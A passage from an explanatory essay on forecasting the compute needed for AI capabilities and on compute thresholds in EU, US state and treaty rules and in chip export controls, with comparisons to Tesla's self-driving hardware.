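Suppose the judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. The judge will be wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76. At D units per token, an ideal judge needs about 1.76 / D tokens.

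People are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge needs s times as many tokens, so the length of text it takes to recognise the model is

K = 1.76 × s / D

The forecaster then picks a length K at which imitation would be good enough. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, used the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. A poll of its staff gave a middle guess of 53 for s. These values require a D of about 0.017. With the constants Epoch AI gives for the Chinchilla law, reaching this D takes about 10³¹ FLOP, for a model with 36 trillion parameters trained on 42 quadrillion tokens.

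The answer is extremely sensitive to the guesses. Doubling K requires halving D, which takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for K, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, therefore spans thirteen orders of magnitude in compute, as much as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu propose narrowing the range for s by timing people as they try to spot machine-written text. They also suggest testing the method on games such as chess and Go, where we already know how much compute was enough.

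Epoch AI presents the result as a soft upper bound, because a machine can be competent without imitating people. Stockfish on a modern computer, for example, plays chess far better than any human but doesn't play like one. To allow for routes that need less compute, Epoch AI moved its estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOP, which would lower an estimate of 10³¹ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted estimates gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI called its inputs "highly speculative" and did not present this forecast as its considered view.

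The number is an upper bound only if several assumptions hold. One is that the scaling law still applies far beyond the data it was fitted to. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and 10³¹ FLOP is more than 15 million times as much. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities of a controlled family of experiments, "not universal physical laws". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of compute used for the fit.

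E causes a worse problem because researchers can apparently estimate it only together with the law's other constants, as Sempere (2023) points out in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. For Chinchilla, E is 1.69, and the required D is just 1% of that. If the true unpredictability of text is 1% lower than the fitted E, models that follow the law would never get closer to human text than the required D, even with unlimited compute. The same mistake would hardly matter in a forecast of GPT-4's error, but here it would mean that a budget of 10³¹ FLOP is not enough.

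There must also be enough text to learn from. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and the calculation needs 140 times that. A developer can reuse text or generate more, but the Chinchilla law doesn't describe the results of doing so. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the usual ways of getting more from a fixed stock of text eventually make a model worse on new text. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising, made models improve steadily with size again, though towards a limit set by the data.

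The last assumption is that a model that can imitate a paper-length text can do research. With s = 53, an ideal judge would recognise the model after about 106 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The human judge needs more text because he misses flaws, which may be harmless habits of style or mistakes in the reasoning. A paper with invented measurements can also look just like a real one unless the judge repeats the experiment.

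Sempere liked the approach but doubted its model of the judge. A judge who knew he was too cautious could update faster, and real people sometimes misread which way evidence points. Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which means that if the condition fails, the number is not an upper bound.

### Compute spent after training

All these laws predict what a model can do from its training compute. They worked best when models answered immediately and developers changed little after the main training run. A model can now use far more inference compute on a hard question than on an easy one.

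*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute and compute used during play can replace each other. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Before each move, a program uses the network to search through a adjustable number of possible continuations. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one position.

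Jones also found that results on small boards predict results on larger ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. But the rates measured in one game don't hold for another. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that strength grew much more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data.

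Language models also began to use more compute at answer time in place of more training on a large scale in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. With the same training compute, it solved 93% when a scoring program chose among a thousand attempts at each problem.

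More attempts help most when there is a way to recognise a right answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A computer can check which attempt at a mathematical proof worked. A self-driving car can't drive through a junction a hundred times and keep the best result. It can compare plans in a simulation, but it has little time to do so with 36 camera frames arriving each second.

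*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds no general scaling law for inference compute, because the gain depends on the method, the difficulty of the problem and how reliably answers can be checked. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that developers who expect to sample many answers should train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

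A carmaker with a fixed on-board computer could use more training compute to reduce the search the car has to do. If the trade-off were the same for driving as for Hex, ten times the training compute would let the car perform equally well with a fifteenth of the search. Nobody has published such a rate for driving, and more training can't reduce the car's computation below one pass through the network.

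### Tools and further training

Developers can also improve a finished model by teaching it to use a calculator or by training it further on good examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such changes by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If the changed model performs like an unchanged model trained with five times as much compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

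Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and several had gains above 20. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 used more than 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, and teaching Toolformer to use tools added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute.

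Some techniques also take more inference compute, so Davidson and colleagues' figures give rough exchange rates to set beside Jones's.

| Technique | Extra inference compute | Equivalent training compute | Training equivalent of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More search in Hex (Jones) | 15-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| Reasoning step by step | 10-fold | More than 9-fold | More than 9-fold |
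| Choosing among 100 answers to mathematics problems | 200-fold | More than 26-fold | More than 4-fold |
| An agent that plans and retries programming tasks | 80-fold | More than 10-fold | More than 3-fold |

The last column assumes that the trade follows a power law, and most of the gains are minimum figures. Davidson and colleagues took the gains from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies only to certain tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

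Marin accurately predicted the Delphi model's error, but no forecast of that error could have shown how much later training would add. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* is a version of the model trained further on hard competition mathematics, with a reward for each right answer. The reward rose from about 4% to 29%, though part of the gain may be memorisation because the model went through the same problems twenty times.

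*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many models to estimate the best scores that models reach after further training, for a given amount of compute in the main run. Most of these ceilings stayed about the same over time, but the one for mathematics kept rising. A compute budget that seemed too small for a certain mathematics score could therefore have been enough a year later.

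### When small runs are good evidence

Smaller runs give the strongest evidence that a compute budget is enough when the developer will use the same method for the large run, including the training data, later training and inference compute. If someone finds a better method, the developer will probably need less compute than forecast, so a sound claim that the budget is enough still holds. But the same curve can't show that a budget is too small for the new method, because it covers only the old one.

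Developers also have to measure the capability itself in the small runs, and at least some of the small models must show it. If models score 40%, 50% and 60% as compute triples each time, a developer has reason to expect about 70% after another tripling. Expecting 99.99% after five triplings would be much riskier, because scores may level off at 90%. For a driverless car, the useful measure is how often the software makes a dangerous mistake, and small networks make such mistakes often enough for developers to measure the rate.

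How far a developer can extrapolate from smaller training runs depends on what they want to predict. Error has been predictable across 300-fold and even 10,000-fold increases in compute. When test scores were near zero, an ordinary scaling law failed to predict them across a tenfold increase.

Tesla's latest software shows how easy it is to break these conditions. The network in FSD v15 is reportedly ten times as large as the previous one, and Tesla claims 25 times fewer critical interventions. These two versions don't establish a trend, because a line fits any two points and Tesla has not shown that size was the only thing that changed. Extending that line would predict that another tenfold increase in size would cut interventions by a factor of 25 again, from one every 50,000 miles to one every 1.25 million. To measure the effect of size alone, Tesla could train networks of half a billion,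 one, two, five and ten billion parameters on the same data and test them all on the same recorded drives. It could have run a smaller version of that experiment in its data centres before it sold the first Hardware 3 car.

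## Compute thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Unlike a developer, which can train small networks before paying for a large one, a legislature has to write one rule for many developers, most of whose models don't exist yet. The rule often specifies a number of operations, and this compute threshold can serve as a trigger, an exemption or a cap.

### Triggers, exemptions and caps

A trigger subjects models above a compute threshold to scrutiny, such as safety tests or a report to a regulator. An exemption leaves models below the threshold alone because they are presumed safe enough. A cap forbids training above the threshold, on the assumption that nobody can build anything dangerous below it.

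To work as a trigger, a compute threshold only needs to correlate with danger, so that dangerous models are more common above it than below it. Suppose developers train 100 models above a threshold, and 20 of them are dangerous. They also train 10,000 models below it, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. On average, one of those will be dangerous, so 20 of the 21 dangerous models will be above the threshold, which makes it an excellent trigger.

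If the same threshold serves as an exemption, the chance that at least one dangerous model escapes scrutiny is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A regulator might accept that risk if the model could help someone defraud a few hundred people, since the alternative is to inspect 10,000 models, but not if it could help someone start an epidemic. An exemption therefore depends on the claim that compute below the threshold is almost never enough for serious harm with the methods developers actually use.

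A cap requires a stronger claim about what can be built below it. The models that companies happen to train below the limit are poor evidence of what a government or a criminal group could build if it deliberately looked for the most dangerous model the cap allows. The claim also has to cover methods that people invent while the cap is in force, since the cap gives anyone who wants a more capable model a strong reason to look for them.

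Most legislators present their thresholds as triggers. But a trigger also works as an exemption if no other rule covers the models below it.

### The European Union

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP mainly triggers legal duties. Providers of models above it must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies the threshold.

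Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. If the model will pass the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may use 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Besides fine-tuning, the total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a teacher model for distillation. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher that it never releases and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a student. The student may acquire most of the teacher's abilities, but its total leaves out about 95% of the compute used to produce them.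 Inference compute used after release doesn't count either, however long the model reasons about each question.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing, with test results or forecasts from smaller training runs, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission treats a dangerous ability as a risk even if the provider has taken measures against it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

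The EU doesn't fully exempt models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate them too, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But somebody first has to notice that such a model is dangerous, and its provider has no duty to report having trained it.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach that level. Davidson and colleagues found that changes using far less compute can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so this rule will miss many important modifications.

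A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether a model that produces text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose" at all. The Commission's own examples show how rough this threshold is. A language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and is above it, while one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² and is below it. In both cases, what the model can do overrides the threshold.

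The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't require a new law. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April.

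### The United States

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and other material changes, but not the use of the finished model. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, the latter normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

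California cannot designate a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations under this law, so the threshold also exempts smaller models. The legislators wrote in their findings that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California may then need another law. For now, they encourage frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

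By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still covers frontier models. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold. As training runs grow, keeping up with the frontier means raising the threshold, although the legislative findings include a warning about models behind the frontier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The statute has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also counts training after the original run toward it (New York State Senate).

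The bill that New York's lawmakers first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Willkie (2025). The final version adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that definition has no such clause. New York thus dropped the provision aimed most directly at small models that acquire the abilities of large ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

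The best-known federal threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report computer clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

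The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last days in office, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it controlled. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of models above the same threshold. When New York amended its law in March 2026, Cooley described the American approach as state-led in the absence of federal legislation.

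### Why regulators count compute at all

Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds largely because regulators can measure compute early. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, or count its users until it is on sale. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without revealing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. A developer who trains with less compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

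They think a model above the threshold should be tested, and its final safeguards should depend on the results rather than on the threshold. If a regulator requires precautions before the results are in, the developer should be able to drop any that turn out to be unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized such thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a language model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per training token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the small Llama 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Hooker added that better data, tools and extra inference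 compute can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training total. She proposed thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds, which is to pick out models for closer examination. This reply is good for models above the threshold but weaker for those below it, although Heim and Koessler would also use other measures, such as the number of users, to catch some of them. Hooker's examples are therefore much stronger evidence against using thresholds as exemptions or caps than against using them to trigger closer examination.

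Heim and Koessler's argument for leaving out fine-tuning, that it uses little compute compared with the main training run, is much weaker now. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run. Leaving out the later training would roughly halve the total for such a model.

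### How many models pass the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, two of them with more than 10²⁶. They forecast, with 90% intervals, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165) and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (median 81).

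The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, which is projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40% of this compute will go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the training compute.

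If the count grew at a steady rate from 30 to the median of 165, it would be about 64 in December 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast but too vague to test it. The number of models the EU must supervise will also differ from the forecast because, for example, some models are available only in China, while Kumar and Manning's main database omits many less prominent ones.

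A regulator could cover a steady number of new models each year by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a threshold suits a regulator with a small staff that wants to watch the frontier. It also fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models of the day rather than a fixed level of ability.

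But a relative threshold rises even if the danger stays the same. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a model just below the threshold would have 16 times the physical compute and 144 times the effective compute of a model just below it at the start. Its developer could avoid all scrutiny even if the model were far more capable than those the regulator examined two years earlier. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether the rule would apply to them, because a competitor could raise the threshold by finishing a larger run.

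### How quickly a fixed number erodes

The capability a developer can reach below a fixed threshold still rises, but more slowly. If efficiency triples every year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.2 × 10²³ after four. Three months later it takes less than 10²³, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

Some models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP have matched earlier models trained with more than that on several well-known tests. The table's last column gives the compute the later model would have needed if efficiency had tripled every year.

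| Later model | Training FLOP | Earlier model | Training FLOP | Months between | Predicted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 8 × 10²³ | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
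| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Probably over 10²⁶ | 5 | Over 6 × 10²⁵ |

The first comparison fits a threefold yearly gain almost exactly. In the others, the later model needed between 6 and 25 times less compute than predicted. The compute figures for the later models are calculated from the model sizes and amounts of training text that their developers published. OpenAI has not disclosed the figures for its models, so those are outsiders' estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

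The comparisons also exaggerate the erosion, because they use the most efficient later models and the tests on which those models did well. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 25% and GPT-4o 38%. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that learned largely from text written by other models, scored 3%. Kimi K2 got about half as many answers right as GPT-4.5, although it was better at programming and hard science questions. A small model can apparently learn to reason from good examples more easily than it can store many facts. If so, the same threshold may erode faster for a danger that depends on programming, such as hacking, than for one that depends on rare technical knowledge.

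Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. A regulator might lower it because algorithms have improved, or raise it if tests show that the models it covers are harmless or if so many companies exceed it that supervision becomes too expensive. France and Germany can therefore want a higher threshold for triggering obligations while the same evidence of erosion is a reason to lower a threshold for exempting models, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

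### Caps in treaty proposals

In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling as training became more efficient. In November 2025 his institute, MIRI, published a detailed draft agreement meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, before people know how to do so safely.

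The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but monitored. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so that nobody could keep improving a large model from before the ban without restriction.

To verify this, inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at half their top speed would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone using only one cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly break the ban, but could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in two weeks.

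Nobody can prove that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low to allow a dangerous model. By Cotra's estimate, a human brain performs about that many operations between birth and age 32. Brains start with a structure that evolution shaped, and the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred either way. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that no possible method could produce human-level intelligence under the cap. The cap makes more sense as a limit based on known methods, which don't produce anything close to superintelligence with that much compute.

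But known methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2025. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough after 8.4 years. If it grows tenfold every year, which is Ho's best guess, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough after four years.

The coalition's technical body could lower the limits as this happens. To offset a threefold yearly gain, it would have to cut the cap to a third every year. After just over a year, the cap would be below the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and after about four years it would be 10²² FLOP. A ban on such small runs would affect many harmless projects, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

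MIRI's draft therefore also bans some of the research that makes AI training more efficient. If this worked, the best methods known would stay roughly the same, and the cap would need to fall much more slowly. But inspectors would find this research harder to monitor than chips, because a few people with a modest computer can work on an algorithm in private, and a government might want to keep a discovery to itself.

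The cap might also slow this research by itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer methods save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones. Researchers who can't do large runs also can't see which methods work best at that scale, and they get no new large teacher models to distil from. But developers can make up for some missing training with more inference compute, as Jones did in Hex, and a limit on training alone doesn't prevent this. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed limiting both, with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running a model. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, a sign of how little agreement there is on what amount of compute is safe.

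### Chip limits that counted the wrong quantity

The United States has tried to restrict China's AI development by limiting which chips it can buy. In October 2022 it restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. The H800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 and below the limit of 600, but kept the H100's arithmetic speed for typical neural network training.

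Large training runs need fast connections because thousands of chips have to share their results. Programmers can partly make up for slow connections by having the chips exchange data while they calculate, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The US had already blocked the H800 in October 2023, when it dropped the rule's condition on data rates and relied on a chip's arithmetic speed and that speed per unit of chip area.

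Nvidia then made the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The rule scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. But it can read four trillion bytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. As with Hardware 3, memory bandwidth determines how fast a chip can write text for a single user. A model with ten billion parameters, stored in 20 gigabytes, can produce up to 200 pieces of text a second on an H20 and 167 on an H100. The H100's faster arithmetic is an advantage again in a busy service, where the chip answers many users at once and reads each parameter once for all of them.

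The rule partly worked, because the H20 is a poor chip for training. The rule's weakness mattered more once o1 and later reasoning models began to use much more inference compute. In April 2025 the US began to require licences for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, but that summer it agreed to grant licences for the H20. In January 2026 it adopted a rule that makes chips eligible for case-by-case approval only if they are below limits on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

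### Where the comparison with cars holds

Tesla's mistake with Hardware 3 resembles the one in the export rules. In both cases, people relied on arithmetic speed and underestimated how much memory would matter. Tesla's record also gives reason to distrust precise compute estimates for any capability that nobody has built. Tesla knew its own chip, had data from its cars and employed good engineers, yet if AI4 turns out to be just enough, its 2016 computer was at least 35 times too slow.

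The laws count training compute, and exemptions and caps depend on claims that a given amount is not enough for a dangerous capability. Such claims fail when somebody finds a method that needs less compute, as happened with chess on a 1994 desktop computer. Tesla made a different kind of claim, that one small computer was enough for inference. A developer can run a dangerous model in a data centre, with far more inference compute than a car can carry. It would therefore be wrong to infer from Tesla's case that dangerous capabilities must also take more compute than people think, and that legislators can safely raise their thresholds.

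Capabilities differ in how reliable a model must be. A driverless car has to avoid a serious mistake for perhaps a million miles, but someone who uses a model to break into computers can fail on almost every attempt. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. A model could therefore be far too unreliable to drive a car and still be dangerous.

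Tesla earned money by telling customers that its computer was enough, whereas an AI company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to argue that a model below the threshold, or even somewhat above it, is too weak to matter. In both cases, the party that knows the most about the system benefits from a particular answer. The EU puts the burden of proof on the provider when a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission has to make the case for a smaller model.
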